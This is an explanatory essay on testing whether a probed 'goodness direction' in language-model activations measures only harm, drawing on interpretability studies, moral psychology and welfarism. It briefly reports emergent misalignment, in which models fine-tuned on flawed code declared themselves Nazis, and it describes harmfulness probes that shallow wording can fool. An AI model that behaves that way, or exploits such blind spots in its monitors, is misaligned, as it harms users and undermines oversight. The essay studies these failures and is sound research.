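# Whether a probed goodness direction is only a harm-and-care direction

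## What a goodness direction is and how it is checked

As a language model reads a text, it computes many numbers, called activations. A goodness direction is a direction in the space of these activations along which texts range from morally bad to morally good. To look for one, researchers give the model texts that people have already labeled good or bad, record the activations, and find the combination that best separates the two groups. If the search succeeds, they can compute a moral score for a new text from its activations, without asking the model a question. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks compute and how.

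### Activations, probes and directions

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations, usually between a few hundred and several thousand. Each list can be pictured as a point in space, just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper. A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, which can't be drawn but has the same geometry.

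A single number in the list rarely means much. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how one artificial neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted mixtures of all the numbers. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction and that an activation's distance along it measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples. So it is an open question whether any given model has a direction for goodness.

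The usual tool for finding a direction is a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations. For a good-or-bad question it computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for one text, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant added to that sum. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the result to a number p between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the text is good. Training adjusts w and b until the probe makes as few errors as possible on the sorted texts. The trained weights w point along the goodness direction.

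The difference-in-means direction is cruder and needs no training. It is the average activation of the good texts minus the average activation of the bad texts: w = μ_good − μ_bad.

In a toy model with three activations per text, two good texts give (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), which average to (3, 1, 1). Two bad texts give (1, 3, 1) and (1, 5, 1), which average to (1, 4, 1). Subtracting the bad average from the good one gives w = (2, −3, 0), and b = 3.5 puts the dividing line halfway between them. A new text with activations (3, 2, 5) scores 6 − 6 + 0 + 3.5 = 3.5. Since σ(3.5) is about 0.97, the probe classes the text as good. Another text, with activations (2, 4, 1), scores −4.5, so p is about 0.01. The third activation doesn't affect the score because its average is the same for good and bad texts. The direction includes every average difference between the two sets of texts, and the calculation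 doesn't separate the moral difference from the others.

Logistic regression, the standard way to train a probe, can give a different direction from the difference in means on the same texts. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the difference in means depends only on the centres of the two piles, whereas logistic regression uses every example and may separate the piles more cleanly. Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression can miss the direction the researcher wants when the activations also carry another feature that overlaps with that direction but varies independently of the labels. Logistic regression tilts w to reduce the interference from this feature, while the difference in means does not. In their experiments on true and false statements, the two methods classified about equally well,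 but interventions along the difference-in-means direction had more effect on the model's outputs. Their argument applies only to features that vary independently of the labels. If every text in the bad pile is also violent, both methods will give a direction that includes violence.

### Why anyone wants such a direction

The most ambitious reason comes from *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth published in 2022. (Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to pursue.) Wentworth assumed that a capable AI contains a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal and looks for ways to reach it, and that the AI holds recognisable internal versions of human concepts. With good enough interpretability tools, researchers would then find the search process and the AI's internal concept of the alignment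 target, which might be human values or the user's intention, and rewire the search to aim at that concept.

A goodness direction is one candidate for the concept the plan would aim an AI at, so its accuracy matters a great deal. Wentworth granted that retargeting doesn't settle which target to choose, and that aiming a superintelligence at a slightly wrong one would be fatal. Wentworth guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express in an AI's internal language than "human values". Readers also criticised the search half of the plan. One commenter argued that efficient systems rely on shortcuts made for a single goal. For example, if the chess program Stockfish were told to maximise its pawns instead of winning, its endgame tables would become useless. If the commenter is right, an AI with a flawless concept of goodness could still be bad at acting on it.

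More modest uses don't require the search. A probe can monitor a model while it works. In a technique called steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the model's activations, which can push its output towards one end of the scale.

Interest in moral directions grew in 2025, when Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment. Models they trained to write flawed code also began to call themselves Nazis and misbehave in other ways. In the discussion under *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an online essay on how many dimensions human values have, one commenter took such results as a sign that one or a few directions contain a model's whole understanding of morality. Another commenter objected that a direction only shows where the model's current thoughts fall on a scale of goodness the model already has, and that the numbers in the direction do not describe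 goodness. This commenter added that a model probably has a direction for "elephant" too, but nobody could teach an alien what an elephant is by sending it one number. The first commenter largely agreed, and said that the model's conception of goodness is in the weights that the direction acts on.

I think the objection is correct, but a direction can be useful without explaining goodness, just as a thermometer is useful without explaining heat. The objection does mean that a direction reflects whatever the model has learned about goodness, including any gaps in what it has learned.

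Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that the model's version of goodness is good enough. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the question *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they argue that many things correlate with real goodness but sometimes differ from it in big ways, such as a direction that puts too much weight on social consensus. They add that an AI can have a concept of goodness without that concept driving its behavior. The worry that the direction tracks only harm and care is a narrower version of their first doubt, and it is easier to test because it concerns a specific alternative to goodness.

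### The first moral directions

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, found what they called a "moral direction" in BERT, Google's 2018 language model. They put verbs such as steal, lie, love and help into questions like "Should I lie?" and computed an embedding for each question, a list of numbers that represents the whole sentence. They then used principal component analysis to find the axis along which the embeddings varied most, which accounted for 25.64% of the variance. A phrase's moral score is its position on that axis, on a scale where "killing people" scores −1.

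The scores matched human opinion fairly well, correlating at 0.78 with the yes-or-no answers of 29 students and at 0.79 with those of 234 people recruited online. Context also affected the scores, and "killing time" scored 0.4. But when Schramowski and colleagues replaced their chosen verbs with random ones, the main axis correlated with human answers only moderately or not at all, so much of the moral content came from the choice of cases. Some of the mismatches with human answers suggest that the direction may track harm. "Eating meat" scored −0.6, while the students averaged 0.0 and the online group 0.8. "Having a gun to defend myself" scored −0.7; the students agreed with BERT, but the online group was evenly split. Both phrases bring death or injury to mind and scored about as badly as stealing, though two phrases prove little.

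Researchers at FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, later looked for a direction for wellbeing. They used pairs of scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral judgements, where the task is to pick the more pleasant scenario. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023) gives the example of somebody buying a new toothbrush whose bristles either feel soft or hurt the gums. The fuller write-up, *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024), reports that the first principal component of an OpenAI embedding model picked correctly 73.9% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a version of BERT that other researchers had trained on all the labelled examples reached 74.6%. The FAR AI team used labels only at the end, to learn which end of the axis was the pleasant one and where to put the threshold.

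Pleasantness differs from moral goodness, since immoral people can have pleasant experiences. The result is still relevant because it shows how readily a direction close to pleasure and pain appears in a model that nobody trained to have one. Freire and colleagues also note that a dataset built to isolate one concept is itself a form of supervision, which is consistent with the result for BERT's verbs.

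### Why researchers use anchors

Checking a direction means comparing its classifications with the right answers, which are available for truth. Marks and Tegmark restricted their main datasets to simple, uncontroversial statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and anyone can check the labels with arithmetic or an atlas. There is no comparable reference for whether an act is wrong, and philosophers disagree about what would settle it.

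Researchers therefore rely on cases where almost everybody gives the same verdict, and they use that verdict as the label. These cases are anchors. For example, almost everybody agrees that torturing a prisoner for fun is bad and that pulling a stranger out of a river is good. Researchers use some anchors to find the direction and new ones to check it. Disputed cases work poorly for both. If a critic objects to a probe's score for a text about abortion, nobody can tell whether the direction is faulty or the critic just holds a different view on abortion.

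A high score on fresh anchors rules out some failures. Barez and colleagues describe a further check, the control task, in which researchers retrain the probe on the same texts with random labels. A probe that still does well is fitting noise. Researchers can also shift the model's activations along the direction and see whether its behaviour changes. Neither check identifies what the direction measures, because a feature that merely correlates with the label can pass both.

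Truth probes have had this problem. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses work by Levinstein and Herrmann, who tested probes that other researchers had trained to detect truth and found that the probes failed on statements containing "not". They concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training sets. Probes for preferences could also have this problem. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* points out that a probe may only be detecting that a task is a maths problem, when the model happens to prefer maths problems.

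Marks and Tegmark tested for one such rival, the probability of the text, by reversing its correlation with truth. The correlation was 0.85 in plain statements about which country a city is in, and −0.63 in the negated versions. It reversed because the most likely word after "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the sentence false. A direction that separates true from false statements in both sets cannot be tracking probability alone. Doing the same for goodness requires guessing which rival feature to reverse.

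### The moral foundations

Moral psychology offers a list of candidates in moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed. The theory divides moral concern into several kinds, called foundations. Its proponents drew the foundations from the moral themes that anthropologists and evolutionary theorists discuss most widely, according to *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*. The standard list has five, and *Do Binding Moral Foundations Predict a Hypothetical Moral Behavior?* includes liberty as a possible sixth.

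| Foundation | Its opposite | A plain example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Harm | A man kicks a dog because he is bored |
| Fairness | Cheating | A student copies an exam and takes the prize |
| Loyalty | Betrayal | A player sells the team's tactics to its rivals |
| Authority | Subversion | A recruit mocks an officer on parade |
| Sanctity, or purity | Degradation | A visitor spits on a shrine |
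| Liberty (sometimes added) | Oppression | A village boss dictates how the neighbours vote |

Care and fairness are called the individualizing foundations because they centre on protecting individual people and treating them justly. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are called the binding foundations because they hold groups and institutions together. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* warns against reading these labels strictly, because a concern for welfare can be about a group and a concern for purity can be about one person's body. The list of foundations is not final. *Moral echoes* divides fairness into equality and proportionality, and notes that researchers disagree about whether care or fairness is the most important foundation.

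People also weigh the foundations differently. Across four studies in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009), Graham, Haidt and Nosek found that liberals endorsed and used care and fairness more than the other three, whereas conservatives drew on all five more equally. A direction that covered only care would leave out much of what many people mean by right and wrong. Some psychologists dispute that the foundations are separate and hold that people see harm in everything they condemn. Interpretability researchers have begun to train a separate probe for each foundation, as in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026).

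Torture, murder and cruelty are the most natural anchors for badness, and all three belong in the first row of the table. A direction that tracked only harm and care would therefore score them all correctly. The harm-only hypothesis is that a supposed goodness direction tracks only harm and care. The questions are whether it holds for the directions researchers find, which tests could show it to be false, and whether anchors for fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity can be added without taking sides in unsettled disputes.

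## Why a harm detector can pass a test of goodness

Suppose a researcher tests a direction on pairs of anchor texts, one morally good and one morally bad, and counts a pair as correct when the good text gets the higher score. A score that measures only harm, with its sign reversed so that less harmful texts score higher, gets a pair right whenever the bad text is also the more harmful one. Adding more pairs of this kind doesn't help distinguish a harm score from a goodness score, because both rank the texts in the same order.

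In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) gives a short proof that perfect accuracy does not establish what a score measures. Let T be the property a researcher wants to measure and N some other property, each equal to 1 or 0. A mixed score such as T + 0.4N is 1 or 1.4 for texts that have T and 0 or 0.4 for texts that lack it, so it ranks every text with T above every text without it, just as a score of T alone does. The two scores behave differently only when N changes and T stays the same, because then only the mixed score changes. If badness (T) and harm (N) always coincide in the anchors, even a score that measures only N would be perfectly accurate on them.

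### A hundred pairs

Suppose a researcher checks a direction on 100 anchor pairs. In 92 of them, the bad text involves more harm than the good text. The other 8 differ only in something else, such as whether a player keeps to the rules of a game with nothing at stake. Suppose also that any detector gets 3% of pairs wrong when they differ in the quality it detects. A goodness detector then has a 3% error rate on all 100 pairs, while a harm detector has that rate on only 92 and performs at chance on the other 8.

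| Expected number correct | 92 pairs that differ in harm | 8 pairs that don't | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodness detector | 89.2 | 7.8 | 97.0 |
| Harm detector | 89.2 | 4.0 | 93.2 |

In general, if a share h of the pairs differ in harm and the error rate is e, the goodness detector's expected accuracy is 1 − e and the harm detector's is h(1 − e) + (1 − h)/2. The gap between them is (1 − h)(½ − e), which is zero when every pair differs in harm. Here it is 0.08 × 0.47, or just under 4 percentage points.

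A gap of 4 points is hard to see in 100 pairs, because chance alone moves either total by about 2. The harm detector would score 95 or better in roughly 29% of such tests. A total of exactly 97 is only about 5.6 times as likely from a goodness detector as from a harm detector, and a total of 95 is slightly more likely from the harm detector. A researcher who looked only at the total would need nearly 300 pairs with the same mix to keep the chance of mistaking either detector for the other to 5% or less.

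Reporting the 8 pairs separately is much more informative. A goodness detector orders each pair correctly with probability 0.97 and a harm detector with probability 0.5, so each correct answer favours goodness by 0.97/0.5, or 1.94 to 1. Eight correct answers favour it by 1.94⁸, or about 200 to 1. Someone who initially thought the harm-only hypothesis ten times as likely as the goodness hypothesis would then think the goodness hypothesis about twenty times as likely as the harm-only one.

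Each wrong answer favours harm by about 17 to 1, because a goodness detector would give it with probability 0.03 and a harm detector with probability 0.5. With seven right and one wrong, the evidence for goodness drops to about 6 to 1, and with six right the evidence favours harm by about 5 to 1. If a direction must get at least seven of the eight right to pass, a harm detector will pass 3.5% of the time and a goodness detector will fail 2.2% of the time. These 8 pairs, scored separately, are therefore at least as useful as the 300 pooled ones.

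The figure of 200 to 1 depends on the eight pairs being free of harm. If four of them involve harm, the harm detector can classify those four as well as the goodness detector can, and the odds fall to 1.94⁴, about 14 to 1. If all eight involve harm, the result doesn't favor either detector. Harm is easy to overlook when choosing pairs. For example, a student who wins a prize by copying an exam may seem only to have been unfair, but another student has lost the prize. The calculation also treats the eight answers as independent. If all eight bad texts contain the word "cheat" and the probe responds to that word, eight correct answers provide little more evidence than one. Finally, the odds compare only goodness and harm, and a direction that tracks a third feature could also get all eight right.

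### How training tilts the direction

The same imbalance can distort a direction before anybody tests it. Suppose a model represents harm and unfairness as two features at right angles. Most of the bad anchors are assaults and killings, so the bad anchors average 4 units more harm than the good anchors but only 0.5 units more unfairness. Subtracting the good mean from the bad mean gives the direction (4, 0.5), on which a higher score means worse.

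The cosine between two directions is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The fitted direction, (4, 0.5), has length √(16 + 0.25), or about 4.03, so its cosine with the pure harm direction is 4/4.03, or 0.99. Its cosine with (1, 1), which weights harm and unfairness equally, is 4.5/(4.03 × 1.41), or 0.79. The fitted direction is therefore about 7° from pure harm and 38° from equal weighting.

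Each unit of harm now moves the score eight times as far as a unit of unfairness. If the average good anchor is at zero on both features, the dividing line falls at a score of about 8.1. A text can cross it with a little over 2 units of harm, but a text with no harm would need more than 16 units of unfairness.

This direction still responds to unfairness, so it would correctly order two texts that differed only in unfairness. But texts rarely match exactly in everything else. Suppose the worse text of a pair has one more unit of unfairness, and the two also differ in harm by a random amount, normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. The fitted direction would order such pairs correctly about 55% of the time, while a direction that weighted harm and unfairness equally would do so 84% of the time. A direction with a cosine of 0.99 to harm is therefore barely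 better than chance on the pairs that matter most.

The example uses the difference in means. Logistic regression would give the same direction if harm and unfairness had the same bell-shaped spread within each pile and varied independently. With other spreads, its direction could lean more or less towards harm.

The problem would remain even if the model had a ready-made feature for goodness that separated the anchors perfectly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can still put weight on a correlated feature in that case, even though the feature adds no accuracy. Their proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance between the dividing line and the nearest examples. A correlated feature that helps with those examples widens the margin, so training uses it. When a line can separate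 the piles, logistic regression also approaches the maximum-margin solution if training runs long enough.

In a toy case, every good anchor sits at +1 on both a goodness feature and a harmlessness feature, and every bad anchor sits at −1 on both. A probe that uses only the goodness feature and a probe that mixes the two equally both classify every anchor correctly. The first has a margin of 1 and the second a margin of √2, about 1.41, so training settles on the mixture. If the anchors also include a good but harmful case, such as a surgeon cutting into a patient to save her life, that case sits at +1 on goodness and −1 on harmlessness. It falls exactly on the mixture's dividing line, and the probe with the widest margin is now the one that uses only goodness.

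Klein found the same dependence on training data in real activations. In one experiment, Klein trained probes on two language models to detect whether a restaurant reviewer liked the service. In the training reviews, opinions of the food and of the service agreed 90% of the time. Klein then tested the probes on reviews that people had rewritten to change only the opinion of the food. On one of the models, among probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best, these changes moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between bad service and good. When food and service opinions were uncorrelated in the training reviews, the shift fell to 2% to 28% for the most accurate probes. Accuracy also did not reliably predict which probes were sensitive to the unwanted property. Across Klein's settings, the rank correlation between accuracy and this sensitivity ranged from −0.61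 to 0.38.

### Two old ideas from psychological testing

Psychologists faced this problem when they tried to measure traits such as honesty and intelligence. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a new test needs two kinds of support. Convergent evidence shows that the test agrees with other ways of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence shows that it differs from measures of other traits. A test lacks discriminant validity if it correlates too highly with a test it was supposed to differ from.

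Campbell and Fiske's classic example is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test, which R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts, on remembering names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising mental states, correlated with one another at between 0.23 and 0.31. They correlated at between 0.29 and 0.40 with parts of a general mental alertness test that used a different kind of task. Because the social parts correlated slightly more with ordinary intelligence than with each other, Campbell and Fiske concluded that the results did not support social intelligence as a separate dimension.

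A goodness direction's agreement with human verdicts on anchors is convergent evidence. Discriminant evidence is harder to define here than it was for Thorndike, because harm is one of the things that make acts wrong. A goodness score should correlate with harm across ordinary cases, and a correlation near zero would be alarming. Overall accuracy on anchors does not test whether the score tracks more than harm, so the useful comparisons hold either harm or wrongness fixed. The score should still follow the moral verdict among texts with equal harm, and it should not follow the amount of harm among texts that are equally wrong.

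*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) names the two ways a score can miss its target. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure (the "construct"). Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when the scores also reflect something outside the construct. A direction that ignored unfairness would underrepresent goodness. If it also gave the surgeon a lower score for cutting, its scores would contain construct-irrelevant variance as well.

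Messick adds that people often disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Skill at explaining mathematics in words is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of "mathematical power", the broader goal that American mathematics teachers had adopted. People can also disagree about what counts as missing. Whether a direction that ignores disloyalty is too narrow depends on whether disloyalty is bad in itself, and we can't settle that by measuring activations.

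### Three meanings of "only harm"

The claim that a direction tracks only harm can mean at least three things, and they call for different tests.

The shallowest explanation is that the direction tracks harm vocabulary, such as "kill", "bomb" and "stab", regardless of what the text means. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied probes that classify requests to a chatbot as malicious or harmless. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the datasets they had trained on. But in a set of harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), they wrongly flagged 40% to 80%. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases, with no access to the model's activations, scored between 84% and 100% on the original task.

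Some of what the probes learned seems to have been phrasing rather than alarming words. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content in malicious requests but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classed most of these as malicious, and in the worst case recognised only 8% as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased the same innocent requests, the probes classed between 83% and 100% of them correctly, which points to the original phrasing as the cause. A probe can evidently reach 98% by detecting something much shallower than harm. These figures don't carry over directly to moral directions, because the probes were tested on requests for help and not on descriptions of good and bad acts. BERT's moral direction did better on one harmless phrase with an alarming word, placing "killing time" on the good side.

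A probe that only detects harm-related words is fairly easy to identify by testing it on sentences where the wording doesn't match the harm. "The nurse quietly doubled the patient's dose" describes serious harm in mild words, while "the comedian killed on stage" uses a violent word for something harmless.

"Only harm" can also mean perceived harm, the harm that someone judging an act sees in it. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2018) defines harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable victim, and treats it as something people perceive intuitively and by degrees. In its example, readers who learn that a man intentionally "gished" a little girl, who then cried, judge that he did something immoral, even though "gish" is a made-up verb. On this account, people condemn an act in proportion to how far it breaks a norm, how bad it makes them feel, and how much harm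 they perceive.

This notion is far broader than injury, since the victim can be a person, a group, an animal or the environment, and the damage can be physical, mental or spiritual. If people perceive harm in treason and blasphemy as well as in assault, a direction that tracked perceived harm could order many loyalty and purity cases correctly. This broad sense of harm would also undermine the test on the eight special pairs, because other people might see harm in pairs that a researcher considers harmless. Asking people to rate the harm only partly solves this problem. Schein and Gray argue that people also come to see more harm in an act they already think is wrong.

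Finally, a direction might measure only how harmful an act is, and so score admirable acts the same as neutral ones. Torturing a prisoner might score −10, while waiting for a bus and donating a kidney to a stranger both score 0. A goodness direction might score the donation +5. Anchor pairs that contrast a terrible act with an admirable one would not reveal this difference, because the terrible act scores lower on both directions. A researcher would have to compare admirable acts with neutral ones to find it.

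The difference has a parallel in human psychology. Janoff-Bulman, Sheikh and Hepp (2009), in *Proscriptive versus prescriptive morality*, distinguish proscriptive morality (what people should not do), which is sensitive to bad outcomes and restrains action, from prescriptive morality (what people should do), which is sensitive to good outcomes and prompts action. Across seven studies, they found that people have both and that the two carry equal moral weight. A direction that captured only prohibitions would leave out prescriptive morality, even if it covered every moral foundation.

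### What a welfarist would still want to test

Some people would accept a direction that tracked perceived harm. *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979) defines welfarism as the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends entirely on the goodness of the utilities in it, meaning how well off people are. For a welfarist, an act of disloyalty that leaves nobody worse off, now or later, makes nothing worse, so a direction that ignored it would be correct. The charge of construct underrepresentation would then fail, because the direction would not be missing any part of goodness.

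In the encyclopedia entry *Welfarism*, Bramble notes that the things that seem most obviously bad, such as pain and injury, seem bad chiefly because they make lives worse, and that this makes it natural to suppose, as welfarists do, that all value is about well-being. Torture and murder are such cases. The anchors that fail to separate a harm detector from a goodness detector are therefore also the cases that make welfarism look plausible, and a high score on them can't be used to argue against welfarism.

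The reply has limits. Welfarists care about actual welfare, so if people see harm where nobody is worse off, a direction that copied their perceptions would be wrong by welfarist standards too. Welfarism, in the form Bramble describes, is a theory of which outcomes are better, and applying it to right and wrong acts takes a further premise, such as the consequentialist one that only the value of outcomes decides what people ought to do. A welfarist also has no reason to accept a vocabulary detector, or a scale that stops at harmlessness, since benefits count as much as losses. One could test for benefits by checking whether the direction scores curing a person's chronic pain above leaving it alone.

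Trade-offs need a separate test. An amputation that takes 3 units of welfare from a patient and saves her 10 is a net gain of 7, but a detector that responded only to damage would register only the loss of 3. The same applies when the loss and the gain fall on different people, such as when a city closes a road that some shopkeepers depend on and thousands of residents sleep better as a result.

Welfarists disagree among themselves about distribution. Sen compares utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total welfare, with leximin, which ranks them by the welfare of the worst-off person and considers the next worst-off only to break a tie. Suppose two people have welfare levels of 10 and 1 in one outcome and 3 and 2 in another. Utilitarianism ranks the first outcome higher because its total is 11 rather than 5, while leximin ranks the second higher because its worst-off person has more. If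 the levels in the first outcome were 4 and 1 instead, the totals would be equal, but leximin would still rank the second higher. Nobody need be injuring anybody in these outcomes, so a harm detector may have no basis for ranking them. Sen criticises utilitarianism for ignoring how badly off each person is, and leximin for ignoring how much others stand to gain and how many of them there are.

Bramble separates pure welfarists, for whom only the levels of well-being matter, from impure ones, who may also care how it is spread or whether people deserve it. If a researcher describes equal benefits to John, who is badly off, and Freddy, who is very well off, a pure welfarist seems committed to scoring the two benefits the same, while an impure welfarist can score John's higher. So a test of distribution would show which kind of welfarism, if any, the direction resembles, rather than yield a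 simple pass or fail.

Sen rejects welfarism altogether, and one of the arguments concerns equal pay. A woman can claim the same wage as the men beside her because she does the same work, whether or not lower pay would leave her with less well-being than they have. This argument can be turned into an anchor pair of two offices, in both of which a woman earns £30,000. In the first, the men in the same job also earn £30,000, and in the second they earn £36,000, which she never learns. Nobody is worse off in the second office and the men are better off, so it ranks higher by both the utilitarian sum and leximin. Anybody who accepts the claim to equal pay will say the first office is better, and will mark a direction wrong if it favours the second, though a pure welfarist would mark it right.

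## Auditing a set of uncontroversial cases for harm

The strength of the evidence from a high score on anchors depends on h, the share of anchor pairs that differ in harm. A researcher can estimate h before training a probe by auditing the anchors. The audit requires the texts, a few coders to sort them, and different people to rate them.

### The audit step by step

1. Write out every anchor exactly as the model will read it, including the good half of each pair.
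2. Have at least three coders work separately and mark every foundation that each text engages, not just the main one.
3. Ask other people to rate the texts for harm (how much anyone suffers or loses), wrongness, and severity (how extreme the act is for its kind). Each person gives only one of the three ratings.
4. Report how far the coders agreed, the share of anchors in which the raters saw no harm, and the correlation between harm and wrongness.

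Many lists of uncontroversial morality consist of principles, such as "Don't break promises", and somebody has to write a case before a principle can be used as an anchor. The exact text of that case matters because breaking a promise to drive someone to hospital could do more harm than breaking a promise to drive them to the cinema.

Coders who mark only the main foundation will miss harm, such as the other student's loss in the copied-exam case. Schein and Gray argue that people see more harm in an act they already think is wrong, so the ratings come from separate people. The severity ratings can show whether a list mixes extreme harms, such as murder, with petty unfairness, such as jumping a queue.

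The rule for combining the coders' marks can change the result a lot. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, had three annotators label each scenario of their MoralChoice survey and used the majority label. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests how well models recognise moral foundations in tweets and Reddit comments, counts a foundation as present if any annotator marked it. Suppose each of three coders independently has a 20% chance of seeing harm in a borderline case. The majority rule would then class it as harmful about 10% of the time, and the any-coder rule about 49%.

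Raw agreement can also mislead when a label is rare, because coders nearly always agree to leave it off. In the MoralChoice scenarios with a clear right answer, all three annotators agreed on 83% of the labels for broken rules. But only 53 of the 687 scenarios have the label for killing, and three coders who assigned that label at random, at the same rate, would be unanimous on 79% of the scenarios. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by computing (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). Two coders who agreed about killing in 95% of scenarios would have a kappa of 0.65, since they would agree in 86% by chance.

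An audit should report the correlation between harm and wrongness among the bad texts as well as across all texts, because the overall correlation may reflect only the gap between good and bad texts. Suppose four bad texts have harm and wrongness ratings of (9, 9), (8, 9), (9, 8) and (8, 8), and four good texts have (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2). The correlation is 0.98 across all eight texts but zero among the four bad ones.

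### Strict and loose counts

Whether a case involves harm depends on how the coders define harm. Under a strict rule, a case counts only if its wording describes an act that kills, hurts or burdens somebody. Under a loose rule, it also counts if ignoring the principle would ordinarily leave somebody worse off than following it.

In 2014, the philosophers Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau proposed ten "moral fixed points", claims so basic that denying them would baffle anyone who understood the concepts involved. Their list is a natural one to audit, though they acknowledged that it was incomplete. In it, "wrong" means wrong unless something weightier justifies the act. The table paraphrases the ten claims and gives one reasonable coding.

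| Fixed point | Foundations engaged | Harm, strict | Harm, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is wrong to slaughter a person for recreation | Care | Yes | Yes |
| It is wrong to break a promise someone relies on, just for convenience | Fairness, care | No | Yes |
| It is wrong to humiliate others for pleasure | Care | Yes | Yes |
| It is wrong to torture people for having inconvenienced you | Care | Yes | Yes |
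| It is wrong to burden people severely because of their looks | Fairness, care | Yes | Yes |
| It is admirable to thank a benefactor who made a great, selfless sacrifice | Fairness | No | No |
| There is some reason to help people in distress when helping is easy | Care | No | Yes |
| If acting justly costs nothing, one should act justly | Fairness | No | Yes |
| Other people's interests sometimes outweigh one's own | Care | No | Yes |
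| It is wrong to kill many innocent people to satisfy a mild desire | Care | Yes | Yes |

Five of the ten cases involve harm on a strict count, and nine do on a loose count. The broken-promise case shows why the counts differ. It describes a breach, and the only hint of harm is that somebody was relying on the promise. A strict coder goes only by the wording and doesn't count the case, while a loose coder counts it because breaking a promise usually harms the people relying on it.

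Other entries could also be reclassified, depending on what counts as harm. Physical damage is the standard example, but researchers dispute cases such as hurt feelings, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality*. If only bodily harm counts, humiliation and severe burdens are excluded and the strict count falls to three. If a benefactor's hurt feelings count, the loose count rises to ten.

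Suppose researchers wrote one anchor pair for each fixed point. Under the earlier formula, with its 3% error rate, a goodness detector would lead a harm detector by about 24 percentage points if the strict coding were right, and by about 5 if the loose coding were right. The same ten principles could therefore make a fairly good test or a poor one, depending on how much harm the written cases contain.

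The philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral rules divide even more sharply. In *How common morality relates to business and the professions*, Gert explains that the first five forbid directly causing death, pain, disability, loss of freedom or loss of pleasure. The other five concern deception, promises, cheating, the law and one's duty, and breaking them causes harm "usually, but not always". The strict count is therefore five and the loose count ten. Stratton-Lake (2005), reviewing Gert's book *Common Morality*, likewise describes the other five as forbidding acts that cause the same harms. Gert holds that the goal of morality is to lessen harm, so the loose count also follows from his theory.

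Scherrer and colleagues used Gert's rules to build MoralChoice, a survey of 28 language models. Its 687 "low-ambiguity" scenarios each offer a choice between a good action and a bad one, such as waiting for a pedestrian or driving into them. Each bad action was designed to break one rule, but annotators marked every rule they thought it broke.

| Gert's rule | MoralChoice scenarios with this label | Closest foundation |
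|---|---|---|
| Do not kill | 53 | Care |
| Do not cause pain | 307 | Care |
| Do not disable | 70 | Care |
| Do not deprive of freedom | 96 | Liberty |
| Do not deprive of pleasure | 166 | Care |
| Do not deceive | 244 | None |
| Do not break promises | 62 | Fairness |
| Do not cheat | 74 | Fairness |
| Do not break the law | 150 | Authority |
| Do your duty | 435 | Authority or loyalty |

The labels add up to 1,657, or about 2.4 per scenario, but these totals don't show how often the labels overlap. At least 307 scenarios have a harm label, because that many have the label for pain, so at most 380, or 55%, have none of the five harm labels. Every scenario could have a harm label only if the five almost never occurred together. That is unlikely, since one example that Scherrer and colleagues give, throwing a grenade, has three of the labels.

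If the five harm labels were independent of each other, about 205 scenarios, or 30%, would have none of them. On a list like that, a goodness detector would have an expected lead of about 14 points. This estimate is rough, but Scherrer and colleagues published the dataset, so anyone can count the scenarios exactly.

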